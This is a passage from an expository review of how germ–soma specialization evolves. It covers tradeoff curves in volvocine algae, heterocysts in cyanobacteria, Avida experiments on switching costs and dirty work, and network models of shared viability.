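A concave curve favours generalists, so specialization is better only if the initial cost of reproduction outweighs that advantage. The averaging argument from the previous section still applies to the cells that reproduce, so in the best group they all have the same fecundity and any other cells are sterile. The remaining questions are how many cells should be sterile and how much the others should reproduce.

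Let v_max be the viability of a sterile cell, and let b\* and v\* be the fecundity and viability of each cell in the best group of generalists. Suppose a small fraction p of these generalists become sterile. Group fecundity falls by the fraction p, and group viability rises by the fraction p(v_max − v\*)/v\*. Fitness is a product, so the change pays if the proportional gain in viability is the larger of the two, which requires

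v_max > 2v\*.

A sterile cell must be more than twice as good at keeping the group alive as the generalist it replaces. Michod and colleagues also derive a version of this condition that does not depend on adding up the cells' viabilities, in which group viability must rise proportionally faster than the share of soma.

When v_max is only slightly above 2v\*, the reproducing cells should still do some of both tasks. They should become pure germ only when v_max is at least b_max times the steepness of the curve at its germ end. At that point, each extra unit of fecundity makes up for the viability lost, all the way to the end of the curve.

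The curve v = 1 − b² illustrates both thresholds. A cell that reproduces very little has a viability close to 1, while a sterile cell has a viability of v_max, so the initial cost is a fraction 1 − 1/v_max of a sterile cell's viability. The best generalists maximize b(1 − b²), which gives b\* = 0.577, v\* = 2/3 and W = 0.385. Soma is therefore favored when v_max exceeds 4/3, which corresponds to an initial cost of a quarter. The curve's steepness at b = 1 is 2, so full germ is favored once v_max reaches 2, which corresponds to an initial cost of a half.

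| v_max | Initial cost | Share of soma | Each reproducing cell | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | 1/4 | none | b = 0.58, v = 0.67 | 0.385 |
| 1.5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | b = 0.71, v = 0.50 | 0.398 |
| 1.75 | 3/7 | 5/12 | b = 0.87, v = 0.25 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | b = 1, v = 0 | 0.500 |

The gain is small at first. At v_max = 1.5, the best arrangement improves on the generalists by about 3 per cent. A group that switched directly to half germ and half soma would do worse than the generalists, at 0.375. Selection could reach complete specialization gradually as the initial cost increased, with the reproducing cells swimming less and less.

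These values assume that the share of soma can be any fraction, but a small colony must change in whole cells. If one cell becomes sterile and the rest make up all the lost fecundity, the change pays on this curve when

v_max > 4/3 + 1/(3(N − 1)).

This value is 1.44 in a 4-cell colony and 1.34 in a colony of 32. The three remaining cells in the small colony must each raise their fecundity by a third, which moves them to a steeper and less efficient part of the curve. In the large colony, the same loss is spread over 31 cells, so each raises its fecundity by only about 3 per cent.

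The swimming data give a rough estimate of the colony size above which a sterile cell contributes more than twice as much to viability as a cell that reproduces and keeps its flagella. Suppose viability is proportional to the colony's net lift, which is its thrust minus its weight. With the *Chlamydomonas* values, a soma cell can support its own weight and that of 28 other small cells, so its net lift is 28 cell weights. A cell that has grown enough to make an N-cell daughter, and still has working flagella, has a net lift of 29 − N. The condition v_max > 2v\* then becomes 28 > 2(29 − N), which holds for colonies of more than 15 cells. This is only an illustration, because colonies are that heavy for only part of their lives and lift is not the same as survival.

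The simplest living species with soma are somewhat larger. *Fossil-calibrated molecular clock data enable reconstruction of steps leading to differentiated multicellularity* gives counts for two genera in which the reproductive cells also swim. A 32-cell colony of *Astrephomene gubernaculifera* may have 30 reproductive cells and a 64-cell colony 60, while a 128-cell colony of *Pleodorina californica* can have more than 70. These colonies resemble the middle rows of the table, where a minority of cells are sterile and the others still do both tasks. They don't show that the curve is concave, because a partly convex curve can produce the same arrangement.

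### Does the curve become more convex as groups grow?

Michod and colleagues predict that the tradeoff is concave in single-celled organisms and becomes increasingly convex as groups get larger, because of the initial cost of reproduction. In a single-celled alga, this cost is small and returns diminish. As colonies grow, the difference in viability between a sterile cell and one that reproduces a little widens until it largely determines the curve's shape.

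In the example above, the part of the curve for reproducing cells never changes and is concave throughout. But once v_max reaches 2, the straight line from soma to germ lies above the points for all generalists, so the tradeoff as a whole favors specialists, as a convex curve does. Michod and colleagues describe such a curve as "convex-like".

The thresholds follow mathematically from the model's conditions and hold for any group that meets them, but the model does not determine the size of the initial cost. The threshold effort e_N has a subscript for group size, but the model contains no formula for how it changes with N. Doulcier and colleagues therefore list the convexity of the tradeoff in large groups among the model's assumptions. The hydrodynamic work makes a rising cost plausible for volvocine algae, but it measures swimming speeds, which do not directly give a survival curve.

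The evidence that single cells have concave curves is weaker. Michod and colleagues note that diminishing returns seem natural in small groups. They also infer concavity from the lack of specialized cells in small volvocine species. Because that inference relies on the theory, the lack of specialists in these species can't also count as evidence for it. A linear curve would explain it too, if only one cell could change at a time and the initial cost was below the threshold.

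How far the prediction extends beyond these algae depends on how a group reproduces. The initial cost rises with colony size because a volvocine mother carries complete daughter colonies. A group that released small single cells that grew into new groups on their own would not have to carry whole new groups before releasing them.

Size may favour soma in such groups for a different reason. Zhang, Libby and colleagues (2026), in *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size*, model organisms that grow from one cell to N cells by repeated doubling and then release their germ cells. Soma cells die at that point. If a fraction p of the cells are germ, each organism leaves Np offspring after log₂N rounds of division. Compared with an organism made entirely of germ cells, its population's growth rate is lower by the fraction

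−ln p/ln N.

If 10 per cent of its cells are germ cells, a 100-cell organism leaves 10 offspring instead of 100, which halves its growth rate. A 10,000-cell organism leaves 1,000 instead of 10,000, which reduces its growth rate by a quarter. Both lose nine tenths of their potential offspring, but the larger organism takes twice as many rounds of cell division to mature, so it incurs that loss half as often.

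Zhang and colleagues then add repeated episodes of stress, in which a group's survival rises linearly with its share of soma. Soma pays if the interval between episodes, measured in rounds of cell division, is shorter than

(s_s/s_g − 1) log₂N,

where s_s and s_g are the survival rates of groups made only of soma and only of germ. Larger groups can therefore benefit from soma when stress is rarer. Once a group has some soma, growing larger also reduces the cost of keeping it, and the optimal share of soma rises in turn. Zhang and colleagues call this a positive feedback between size and specialization.

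Larger groups meet the condition more easily in this model only because their life cycles are longer, so they live through more episodes before reproducing. Since log₂N is the length of one life cycle, the condition amounts to a minimum number of episodes per life cycle, which is the same for groups of every size. If there is exactly one episode per cycle, soma is worthwhile when s_s is more than twice s_g, which matches the condition v_max > 2v\*. If the main danger came once per life cycle, however long the cycle was, size would not make soma more worthwhile.

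A third model, from *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, also points to a minimum size. The smallest organism able to evolve soma cells that can never turn back into germ typically has about 32 to 64 cells. Exceptions occur when the cost of turning soma into germ is extremely high and the cost of the reverse is low.

Among living volvocine algae, larger species have a higher proportion of soma cells. Across 18 species with germ and soma, Zhang and colleagues found that the proportion of germ cells falls as N^(−1.2), so larger species have slightly fewer germ cells in absolute terms too. Their growth-rate formula also fits the data in one rough check. It predicts that *Volvox aureus*, with about 2,040 soma cells and eight germ cells, should grow 3.7 times more slowly than an alga made only of germ cells, and *V. aureus* does grow three to four times more slowly than *Chlamydomonas*.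 But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the pattern across species does not by itself test the cost formula, because size and the share of soma change together. The same pattern would appear if large colonies needed more soma to carry their embryos.

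## Tasks that interfere and the cost of switching between them

A tradeoff curve can also be convex because two tasks interfere, so that a member doing both gets less done on each than its share of effort would otherwise produce. The tasks may need the same part of the cell, one may have a by-product that harms the other, or the member may lose time whenever it switches between them. Unlike the initial cost of reproduction, these causes don't require a parent to build a whole new group before it has any offspring.

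### Why a walled alga cannot swim and divide for long

Each flagellum of a volvocine cell grows from a basal body, a small cylinder just under the cell surface. Basal bodies also have a role in cell division. In *C. reinhardtii*, they sit near each pole of the spindle, the structure that separates the chromosomes (*Chlamydomonas Basal Bodies as Flagella Organizing Centers*). In *Volvox*, the basal bodies and the surrounding material serve as the centrosome, which organizes the protein fibres of the dividing cell (*Molecular and cellular dynamics of early embryonic cell divisions in Volvox carteri*).

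The rigid wall around the cell holds the flagella in fixed positions, so a basal body can't move to a spindle pole while still attached to its flagellum. Biologists call this conflict the flagellation constraint and usually trace the argument to Vassiliki Koufopanou's 1994 work on the volvocine algae.

*C. reinhardtii* stops swimming while it divides. It grows in the light and divides in the dark. One to six rounds of division produce up to 64 small cells inside the mother's wall, and the flagella grow back after the last round.

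In colonial species, the parent cells' flagella can keep beating for about five rounds of division after the basal bodies have detached, long enough to make a daughter colony of 2⁵ = 32 cells. A 64-cell daughter takes six rounds and a 128-cell daughter seven, so if every cell in such a colony reproduced, the colony would stop swimming before its daughters were complete. Soma cells that never divide keep their basal bodies attached and can keep the colony moving.

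The number of rounds depends on the size of the daughter colony, so a cell can't shorten the immobile stage by reproducing a little less. In a 128-cell colony, any cell that reproduces loses this swimming time. The loss puts a sterile cell well above the rest of the tradeoff curve, just as an initial cost of reproduction does. In colonies of up to 32 cells, there is almost no such loss.

Living species fit this account, since soma occurs only in volvocine species with about 32 cells or more. But the explanation based on the weight of the embryos predicts a similar threshold of about 29 cells, so we can't tell from the sizes of living species which of the two problems soma evolved to solve.

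Some flagellated cells, such as the single-celled parasites called trypanosomes, keep swimming while they divide. They first duplicate the basal body and its flagellum, and one daughter ends up with the old flagellum and the other with the new one. *Cell polarity* notes that this makes division complex. The convexity that the flagellation constraint produces therefore results from how volvocine cells are built.

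### Oxygen and nitrogen in cyanobacteria

Cyanobacteria are bacteria that photosynthesize, splitting water and releasing oxygen. Many also fix nitrogen, converting nitrogen gas into ammonia that cells can use. Oxygen destroys the metal clusters in nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so a cell that ran both processes at full rate in the same place would disable its own nitrogenase. Halving photosynthesis would not help much, because the remaining oxygen would still do the damage. A cell that splits its effort evenly between the two processes therefore fixes far less than half as much nitrogen as a specialist, and the tradeoff curve is strongly convex.

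*Anabaena* and related species grow as chains of cells. When nitrogen compounds run short, roughly one cell in every ten to twenty turns into a heterocyst, a cell specialized for fixing nitrogen. It shuts down the part of photosynthesis that releases oxygen and builds a thick envelope that slows oxygen from entering. Respiration uses up most of the oxygen that still gets in. The heterocyst sends nitrogen compounds to its neighbours and receives sugars from them.

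A mature heterocyst never divides, so it is a soma cell in the sense used here. Interference explains why nitrogen fixation and photosynthesis take place in different cells, but it does not fully explain the sterility, because nitrogen fixation conflicts with photosynthesis, not with division. But a heterocyst can't make its own sugar, so even if it could divide, its daughters would have to rebuild their photosynthetic machinery before they could live alone.

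### Doing one task at a time

Some single-celled cyanobacteria, such as *Crocosphaera*, solve the same problem without specialized cells. They photosynthesize and store carbohydrate by day, then fix nitrogen at night. *C. reinhardtii* similarly delays division until dark, when swimming toward the light is useless.

A member that alternates between reproduction and survival faces a linear tradeoff instead of a convex one. If it spends a fraction t of its time only on reproduction and the rest only on survival, its fecundity is b = t and its viability is v = 1 − t. So v = 1 − b, however badly the tasks interfere when it does both at once. Specialists and generalists then do equally well, as they do under any linear tradeoff.

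A cost of switching breaks the tie. If a member that does both tasks loses a fraction c of its time to switching, its tradeoff becomes

v = 1 − c − b.

Specialists never switch, so they still have v = 1 or b = 1. Every mixed strategy now lies below the straight line between them, and the tradeoff is convex by the half-and-half test. Using averages per cell, a group of half-and-half generalists has

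W = (1 − c)²/4,

while a group of half germ and half soma has W = 1/4. With c = 0.1, the generalists' fitness is 0.2025, which is 19 per cent below the specialists'. With an initial cost of reproduction of 0.1, generalists are only 10 per cent below specialists, because specialized germ cells have to pay that cost too.

The size of c depends on how often a member switches tasks. If each switch takes 1 per cent of its life, one switch reduces its output by about 1 per cent, and 50 switches halve it. A member can keep c low by working in long blocks, provided that each task can wait while it does the other. *Crocosphaera* can work this way because it stores carbohydrate, but a colony can't store up swimming to cover the time its members spend on another task.

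Suppose a colony must survive both halves of its life cycle, and its chance of surviving each half equals the share of its cells that are swimming. If all the cells swim in the first half and reproduce in the second, the colony's chance of surviving is 1 × 0 = 0. If half of them swim throughout, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The colony would have the same chance if its cells took turns, with half swimming first and the other half later, but only if they could switch tasks without any loss. A volvocine cell can't do this, because once it has divided into an embryo it can't go back to swimming for its parent colony.

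The order of tasks can also limit the harm one does to another. Goldsby (2011), in *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*, studied this in Avida, software in which self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. Some tasks carried a risk of killing the program that performed them. In one successful group, each program performed a safe task and copied itself, did both again, and then repeated the dangerous task until it died. Its death harmed the group less because it had already left copies. With three tasks, the programs generally evolved to perform them in order of risk, although not all results were statistically significant.

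### Testing the cost of switching

Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, used Avida to test whether switching costs lead groups to specialize. Adam Smith had listed the time saved by not changing jobs as an advantage of dividing labour. Honeybees also face switching costs. A forager that becomes a nurse has to move from the bottom of the hive to the top, and its glands have to change before it can feed the brood.

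In the version of the experiment in Goldsby's thesis, groups of genetically identical programs collected resources by performing nine logic tasks. Each task drew on its own limited supply, so a group collected faster if its members performed a variety of tasks. Generalists and specialists could both provide that variety. A group reproduced once it had collected 500 units. Each time a program changed tasks, it lost 0, 25 or 50 processor cycles, depending on the treatment.

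Goldsby measured specialization by mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about the task from knowing which program is performing it. The score is zero if all the programs do the same mix of tasks, and it rises as each program keeps to its own task. She also repeated the experiment with lower and higher resource requirements. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

| Units needed to reproduce | No switching cost | 25 cycles | 50 cycles |
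|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Specialization increased with the switching cost in the first two rows. In the 500-unit experiment, groups performed five or six kinds of task at every switching cost, so the higher scores came from more specialized members, not from a wider range of tasks.

The effect was much weaker when groups needed 1,000 units, because groups without a switching cost also specialized. Only the difference between no cost and 50 cycles was statistically significant. All groups started with 900 units available, so those that needed 1,000 had to wait for more to flow in, and they did best by drawing on all the supplies at once. When 250 units were enough, groups could leave some supplies for later, and those without a switching cost hardly specialized. The experiment therefore shows that taking turns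 can fail either because switching takes too long or because the tasks can't be postponed.

Specialization also made the programs dependent on each other. When Goldsby disabled the messages between neighbours in groups that had evolved with the 50-cycle cost, the groups' median score fell from 1.05 to zero. Many of these groups could no longer collect enough to reproduce in the time allowed. In a summary published with the data from the 2012 paper, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2013) report that many individuals could no longer perform tasks alone under high switching costs.

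However, all the tasks in the thesis version were ways of collecting resources. Each group had a separate germline from which new groups started, so no program had to give up reproduction to do these tasks. The results support the idea that switching costs favor division of labor among workers. Applying them to sterility requires also assuming that switching between work and reproduction is costly.

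### Work that damages the genome

Alternating between two tasks doesn't help if one does lasting damage that affects the other. Mitochondria and chloroplasts, which supply a cell's energy, produce reactive forms of oxygen that can damage DNA. A cell that does a lot of metabolic work may therefore pass on a damaged genome even if it stops that work before it reproduces. According to the dirty work hypothesis, the division between germ and soma evolved because somatic cells can do this work while germ cells keep their DNA intact.

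In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues tested the idea with 400 competing digital organisms of up to 25 cells each. The cells again collected resources by performing nine logic functions, but eight of these could now alter the genome of the cell that performed them. Once an organism had collected 500 units, the software picked one of its cells at random to found a new organism. A cell could remove itself and its descendants from this draw by executing a particular instruction. Each level of damage had 30 runs.

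Soma was rare when the work did no damage. It was most common at an intermediate level of damage, where each performance had a 0.075 per cent chance of altering any given instruction in the genome. At that level, about 72 per cent of cells were sterile on average, and they did 99 per cent of the damaging work. A sterile cell performed an average of 64 damaging functions, enough to alter about 5 per cent of its instructions, while a germ cell performed 0.6.

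At the highest damage level, a hundred times the intermediate one, somatic cells became rare again. Performing a task once altered about 7.5 per cent of a cell's instructions, more damage than a typical somatic cell accumulated in its whole life at the intermediate level. Programs that did this work soon lost the ability to work or copy themselves, so selection removed the work before sterile workers could evolve.

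In the evolved lineages, some cells first took on most of the damaging work while they could still be chosen to reproduce, and only later became sterile. To test whether that first stage mattered, Goldsby and colleagues spread the damage evenly among all the cells that could reproduce, so that leaving the work to a few cells no longer protected the others. The share of sterile cells fell from 72 to 6 per cent.

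Soma also allowed the organisms to do more dangerous work. In another experiment, some functions were much more damaging than others. Soma evolved in 27 of 30 runs, and in 24 of those 27 the organisms performed the most damaging function. When sterility was impossible, they performed it in only 3 of 30 runs.

Neither the thesis version of the switching experiment nor the dirty work experiment measured how much of both tasks a single member could do, so the shape of the curve is an inference. A simple calculation suggests that dirty work makes it convex. Let v be a cell's work as a fraction of a full workload, and let D be the average number of harmful mutations that a full workload causes. If the mutations are independent, the cell's chance of keeping an undamaged genome, which stands in for its fecundity, is

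b = e^(−Dv),

where e is the base of natural logarithms. This is the curve from Michod's simulation with the two axes exchanged. With D = 4, a cell doing half the work has a 14 per cent chance of staying undamaged, while a full worker and an idle cell average 51 per cent. With D = 0.1, the two figures are both about 95 per cent, so there is little to gain from keeping a separate germ line.

But a convex curve may not have been necessary for soma to evolve in this experiment. Each new organism grew from one randomly chosen cell, so reproduction depended on the average condition of the cells in the draw, and one undamaged germ cell was as good as ten. Suppose fitness is total work multiplied by that average. On the concave curve v = √(1 − b²), a 25-cell organism made of the best generalists scores 25 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 12.5, while one with 24 soma cells and a single germ cell scores 24. The calculation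 ignores limited resources, which would reduce the value of extra soma cells, but it could explain why far more than half of the cells became sterile.

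## How specialists can win without a convex curve

In the basic model, generalists win on a concave curve because all members share viability equally and are interchangeable. If members help only their neighbours, or occupy different positions in the group, specialists can win even though they produce less in total than generalists would.

In *Evolution of functional specialization and division of labor* (2012), Rueffler, Hermisson and Wagner asked more generally when a group of identical generalists should begin to divide its work. They identified three conditions that can favour division of labour: accelerating returns, differences in members' positions, and synergy between members. Guy Cooper, Hadleigh Frost and colleagues then applied the same method to germ and soma in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*.

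### Three conditions and the terms behind them

The method starts with a clonal group in which every cell puts the same effort into survival, at the level that is best for a uniform group. Some cells then become slightly more like soma, and the rest become slightly more like germ. Let x be the change in the first set's survival effort and y the change in the second set's. If both are small, group fitness changes by approximately

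W_s x + W_g y + ½W_ss x² + ½W_gg y² + W_sg xy.

W_s is the rate at which W rises when only the future soma cells put more effort into survival, and W_g is the same rate for the future germ cells. W_ss and W_gg show whether each set's rate rises or falls as its own effort increases. W_sg shows how each set's rate changes as the other set's effort increases.

Differences in the cells' positions affect the first two terms. Since the group starts at its best uniform effort, changing every cell's effort together gains nothing, so W_s and W_g add up to zero. If the cells are in equivalent positions, each rate is zero. But if the future soma cells can help the group while giving up less than the others would, W_s is positive and W_g is negative, and W rises as soon as the two sets' efforts diverge. While x is small, the curvature doesn't matter, because x² is much smaller than x.

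Accelerating returns appear in the two squared terms, which describe the effect of changing one set but not the other. Cooper and colleagues show that these terms can be positive only if fecundity or viability accelerates with effort. Even then, they may not be positive, because a cell that puts more effort into survival has less fecundity to combine with the viability it gains.

The last term represents synergy. Since x is positive and y is negative, this term raises W if W_sg is negative, meaning that help from soma is worth more when germ cells spend less on survival and more on reproduction. Even if neither set gains by changing alone, both can gain by changing together when W_sg² > W_ss × W_gg. Cooper and colleagues call this reciprocal specialization.

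The basic model also relies on the last term unless the curve is strongly convex, so a pair of generalists on a mildly convex curve loses fitness if only one specializes but gains if the other takes on the opposite role. In a pair of generalists, a small change by one cell alone raises W only when α is above 2. A linear or concave curve provides no acceleration, so synergy or differences of position must be strong enough to favor specialization without it.

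### Sharing with neighbours

Yanni and colleagues found that synergy can be strong enough for specialists to win without a convex curve if cells share viability only with their neighbours. In the simplest version of their model, each cell divides its viability equally among itself and its neighbours, while fecundity is still not shared. If every cell neighbours every other, W = VB/N and the model reduces to the basic one.

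Now let the cells form a ring, so that each has two neighbours. Every cell keeps a third of its viability and gives a third to each side. If soma and germ cells alternate, the two neighbours of a soma cell are both germ cells, and they receive two thirds of what it produces. The other third goes to waste, because the soma cell has no fecundity to combine it with. Each germ cell gets a third of a unit from each side, so its viability is 2/3. With N/2 germ cells,

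W = N/2 × 2/3 = N/3.

In a ring of half-and-half generalists, each cell receives as much viability as it gives away, so W = N × 4^(−α). Pure specialists do better when 4^(−α) is less than 1/3, or α is above about 0.79. The curve is concave for any α below 1, so specialists win on concave curves with α between about 0.79 and 1.

For a ring of four cells with α = 0.9, group fitness W is 1.33 for specialists and 1.15 for generalists. The four generalists together produce more viability and fecundity, 2.14 units of each compared with the specialists' 2. But group fitness depends on how much viability reaches cells that can reproduce. That share is two thirds in the ring of specialists, compared with half in a well-mixed group, where the other half stays among the soma cells.

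The share can be higher still if the group is made up of two sets, with each cell neighbouring every cell in the other set and none in its own. One set can then become soma and the other germ, and the only waste is what each soma cell keeps for itself.

| Neighbours of each cell | Help that reaches germ cells | W, half germ and half soma | Pure specialists beat generalists when α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
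| All other cells | 1/2 | N/4 | 1 |
| Two, in a ring | 2/3 | N/3 | 0.79 |
| All five in the other set (N = 10) | 5/6 | 5N/12 | 0.63 |
| All in the other set (N very large) | nearly 1 | nearly N/2 | 0.5 |

The last column compares only generalists with pure specialists. Yanni and colleagues calculate that generalists stop being the best arrangement in the ring at α = 0.75, slightly below the value at which pure specialists overtake them. At α = 0.77, alternating cells that split their effort about five to one between the tasks do slightly better than both. Even at α = 0.8, the best alternating cells keep about 6 per cent of their effort in their minor task, because diminishing returns make the first bit of effort unusually productive. At α = 0.9 that share falls to about 0.1 per cent, which is effectively complete specialization.

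Sharing less raises the threshold, as it does in a well-mixed group. If each cell shares a fraction β of its viability, the ring favours some specialization when α is above 3/(4β). This threshold reaches 1 at β = 3/4, so specialization requires a convex curve when cells share less than three quarters of their viability. Yanni and colleagues also ran simulations in which cells shared nothing at first and β could mutate, and specialists still evolved on concave curves in the ring and in the two-set group.

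### How many neighbours should be soma

Rings and two-set groups are unusually tidy, so Yanni and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb for other networks. Suppose that each cell has z neighbours, half of all cells are germ, and returns are linear. If a fraction f of a germ cell's neighbours are soma, the germ cell receives zf/(z + 1) units of viability. Specialists then beat generalists when

f > 1/2 + 1/(2z).

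For specialists to win, f must be above 3/4 with two neighbours and above 5/8 with four. In a fully connected group, f equals the threshold, so specialists and generalists tie, as they do in the basic model. Specialists therefore benefit when germ cells have more soma neighbours than chance would give them. Having few neighbours helps only because it makes this easier to arrange.

The rule also limits the proportions of germ and soma. Yanni and colleagues conclude that specialists cannot win on a concave curve if fewer than a quarter of the cells are germ. By the same reasoning, the proportion of germ cells also has an upper limit, because each soma cell can help only z neighbours. In a ring with linear returns, the proportion must be between 3/8 and 5/8. So if all cells have about the same number of neighbours, local sharing does not explain colonies such as *Volvox carteri*, where a few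 germ cells depend on about 2,000 soma cells.

### Random networks, filaments and trees

To see how common the effect is, Yanni and colleagues generated random networks and searched numerically for the efforts that maximize W in each. Many of these networks did best with complete specialization even when α was below 1. Generalists did better on every concave curve only when the network had almost no connections or nearly all the possible ones. Specialists won at the lowest values of α when connections were few. Yanni and colleagues conjecture that specialization is most favored when there are just enough connections to make it likely that they link the whole group. The pattern was similar in groups of 10 cells and groups of 100.

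Sparse networks arise easily in biology. When cells divide but fail to separate, each stays attached only to its parent and its offspring, and the group grows as a filament or a branching tree. Red algae fossils from 1.2 billion years ago are filaments, and laboratory-evolved snowflake yeast forms trees. In simulations of both shapes, specialists evolved with α below 1. Larger filaments and trees favoured specialization more strongly, up to a few tens of cells, after which size made little difference. In a closed ring, size has no effect on the threshold.

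Land plants, fungi, and red and brown algae all evolved complex bodies. Yanni and colleagues point out that these lineages have permanent bonds between their cells, and that their early ancestors seem to have grown as simple filaments, sheets or branches. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because permanent bonds also keep a group clonal and let it grow large, and either effect could favour specialization on a convex curve.

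### Branching groups and differences of position

Cooper and colleagues accept that specialists can win on concave curves but argue that filaments and branching groups produce this result for different reasons. Their model replaces β with λ, the fraction of its help that a cell gives to its neighbours; the cell keeps the remaining 1 − λ. Yanni's ring with full sharing corresponds to λ = 2/3.

In a branching group where cells with two neighbours alternate with cells that have three, the cells with three neighbours receive more help, so they lose more surviving offspring if they reproduce less. They should therefore lean toward reproduction, and the cells with two neighbours should lean toward helping. Cooper and colleagues show that this difference in position favours some division of labour for any λ above zero, even on a concave curve. They find the same result for other group shapes whenever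 cells differ in their number of neighbours.

The benefit varies a great deal. With linear returns and λ = 1/2, if the two-neighbour cells raise their survival effort from 0.5 to 0.6 and the three-neighbour cells lower theirs to 0.4, group fitness rises by 4 per cent. Complete specialization would raise it by 20 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the two kinds of cell do best by putting 51 and 48 per cent of their effort into survival, so both are still generalists in practice. The result for branching groups concerns the first step away from uniformity, which a group can take without ever evolving sterile cells.

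Large differences in the number of neighbours can produce extreme proportions of soma. The published reviews of Cooper's paper include a deliberately absurd example in which 1,000 soma cells each connect only to one central germ cell. With linear returns and Yanni's full sharing, W is 500 for this group and about 250 for the same group made of half-and-half generalists. But the germ cell would need to benefit from 500 times the viability that one soma cell produces. The model allows this because it has no ceiling on viability, but a real cell's chance of survival can't exceed 1.

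### Filaments and reciprocal specialization

All cells in a filament except those at the ends have the same number of neighbours, so specialization cannot exploit differences in position. Cooper and colleagues remove the ends by joining them and find that specialization then depends entirely on synergy. With linear returns, λ must be above 1/2, meaning that helpers must give away more than they keep. This agrees with Yanni's ring model, where λ = 1/2 corresponds to β = 3/4. With diminishing returns to helping, λ must be higher.

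In such a ring, neither set of cells gains by changing alone. With λ = 2/3 and linear returns, raising the survival effort of every second cell from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers W by 0.7 per cent. If the cells in between also lower theirs to 0.4, W rises by 1.3 per cent. As in the basic model, a single mutation could change both sets at once. Or a slightly harmful mutation in one set could spread by chance and make specialization worthwhile for the other set.

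Cooper and colleagues stress that specialization still brings an efficiency gain, but in the fitness of the group and not in the output of each cell. The ring shows this clearly. Let Δ be the amount by which each cell's survival effort departs from one half, upward in one set and downward in the other. For every two cells, the ring then has

W = 1/2 + (2/3)Δ².

Doubling Δ quadruples the gain, so W accelerates as cells specialize even though each cell's own returns are linear. Cooper and colleagues prove that reciprocal specialization evolves if and only if it brings accelerating returns at the group level.

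For groups where every cell has d neighbours and returns are linear, the condition is

λμ > d.

Here μ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, which records who neighbours whom. It measures how nearly the group can be split into two sets so that each member's neighbours are all in the other set. When the split is perfect, μ reaches its maximum of 2d, and λ then only has to exceed 1/2.

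| Group | d | μ | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with an even number of cells | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Ring of five cells | 2 | 3.62 | 0.55 |
| Square grid | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| A tiling that does not split perfectly | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Well-mixed group of ten | 9 | 10 | 0.90 |

A ring of five cells does slightly worse than an even ring because two cells of the same type must be adjacent. Some denser tilings have μ = d, and since λ cannot exceed 1, reciprocal specialization in these tilings requires accelerating returns.

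### Well-mixed groups that give away nearly everything

The last row of the table shows that specialists can win without the group having a special shape. In a well-mixed group of n cells with linear returns, they can win if λ is greater than (n − 1)/n. At that value, a helper keeps as much of the benefit as it gives to each of the other members. Above it, the other members each get more, on average, than the helper keeps.

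Cooper and colleagues present this as a direct contradiction of Yanni's finding that well-mixed groups need a convex curve. Peter Yunker, a co-author of Yanni's paper, objected as a reviewer that models with different assumptions can give different results without contradicting each other. He seems to be right. Yanni's model counts each cell as one of its own neighbours, and a cell never keeps less than it gives to any other neighbour, so λ can reach (n − 1)/n but not exceed it.

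Some real cells may exceed the required level of support. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the reproductive cells of cyanobacteria may use more of the fixed nitrogen than the heterocysts that supply it, because growth and division need so much. They give two examples of the extreme case, λ = 1, in which the helper gets nothing: the stalk cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, which help other cells to disperse, and *Salmonella* cells that sacrifice themselves during an infection. *Losing out to improve group fitness*, a commentary on the paper, describes the required level of support as extreme.

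The advantage is also small in large groups. With linear returns and λ = 1, a well-mixed group of half germ and half soma beats generalists by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is a gain of 11 per cent for ten cells and 1 per cent for a hundred. Even a slightly concave curve would cancel the 1 per cent gain, so this exception matters mainly for small groups.

### When the whole group survives or dies together

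Every case of reciprocal specialization requires members to differ in viability, so that help can go to the cells that will use it to reproduce. In a volvocine colony, the beating flagella keep either all the cells near the light or none of them, so the cells share the same viability. Cooper and colleagues show that reciprocal specialization is impossible under this condition, which leaves only accelerating returns and differences of position as ways for specialization to pay.

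The exception for filaments therefore does not undermine the explanation of soma in *Volvox*, where the convexity argument began. A cell's position could still matter in *Volvox*. If flagella near the poles push less effectively, as Solari and colleagues suggested, the colony would lose less swimming ability when cells there reproduce. Yanni's model fits better where cells pass food or another product to their neighbors.

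In both network models, a helper also provides the same amount of help however low its own viability becomes. Yunker questioned this assumption, because a cell that gives away all its viability ought to be dead. Cooper and colleagues reply that cells share just before the moment that decides which survive, so a helper can give everything once and then die. They acknowledge that specialization could be less beneficial if helpers had to stay alive to keep helping.

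### Coordinating who does what

A ring of specialists reaches N/3 only if soma and germ alternate. Staps and Tarnita (2020) noted in *How geometry shapes division of labor*, a commentary on Yanni's paper, that this pattern requires a developmental mechanism that lets cells specialize by location. Cooper and colleagues asked what would happen without such a mechanism.

They let each cell become a helper or a reproducer at random, independently of the others. With linear returns, expected group fitness is then

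W = N[m(1 − m) − (1 − λ)σ²],

where m is the average survival effort and σ² is its variance among cells. The shape of the group does not appear in the formula. Variation among cells lowers W, or makes no difference when λ = 1, so specialists can't win in any group. In the branching, ring and well-mixed groups that Cooper and colleagues examined, diminishing returns did not change this conclusion.

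In Yanni's ring with full sharing, pure specialists with randomly assigned roles have an expected W of N/6, which is half of what alternating specialists achieve and, with linear returns, less than the generalists' N/4. Some assignments of roles can be worse than random. In the branching group with λ = 1/2, the small change that raised W by 4 per cent lowers it by 4 per cent if the two kinds of cell swap roles.

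Real development is likely to fall between perfect order and pure chance. The reviewers asked how accurate the pattern has to be, and Cooper and colleagues reply only that it cannot be fully random. For the ring we can work it out. Suppose each cell takes its correct role with probability q, independently of the others. Expected fitness with full sharing is then

W = N[q² + (1 − q)²]/3.

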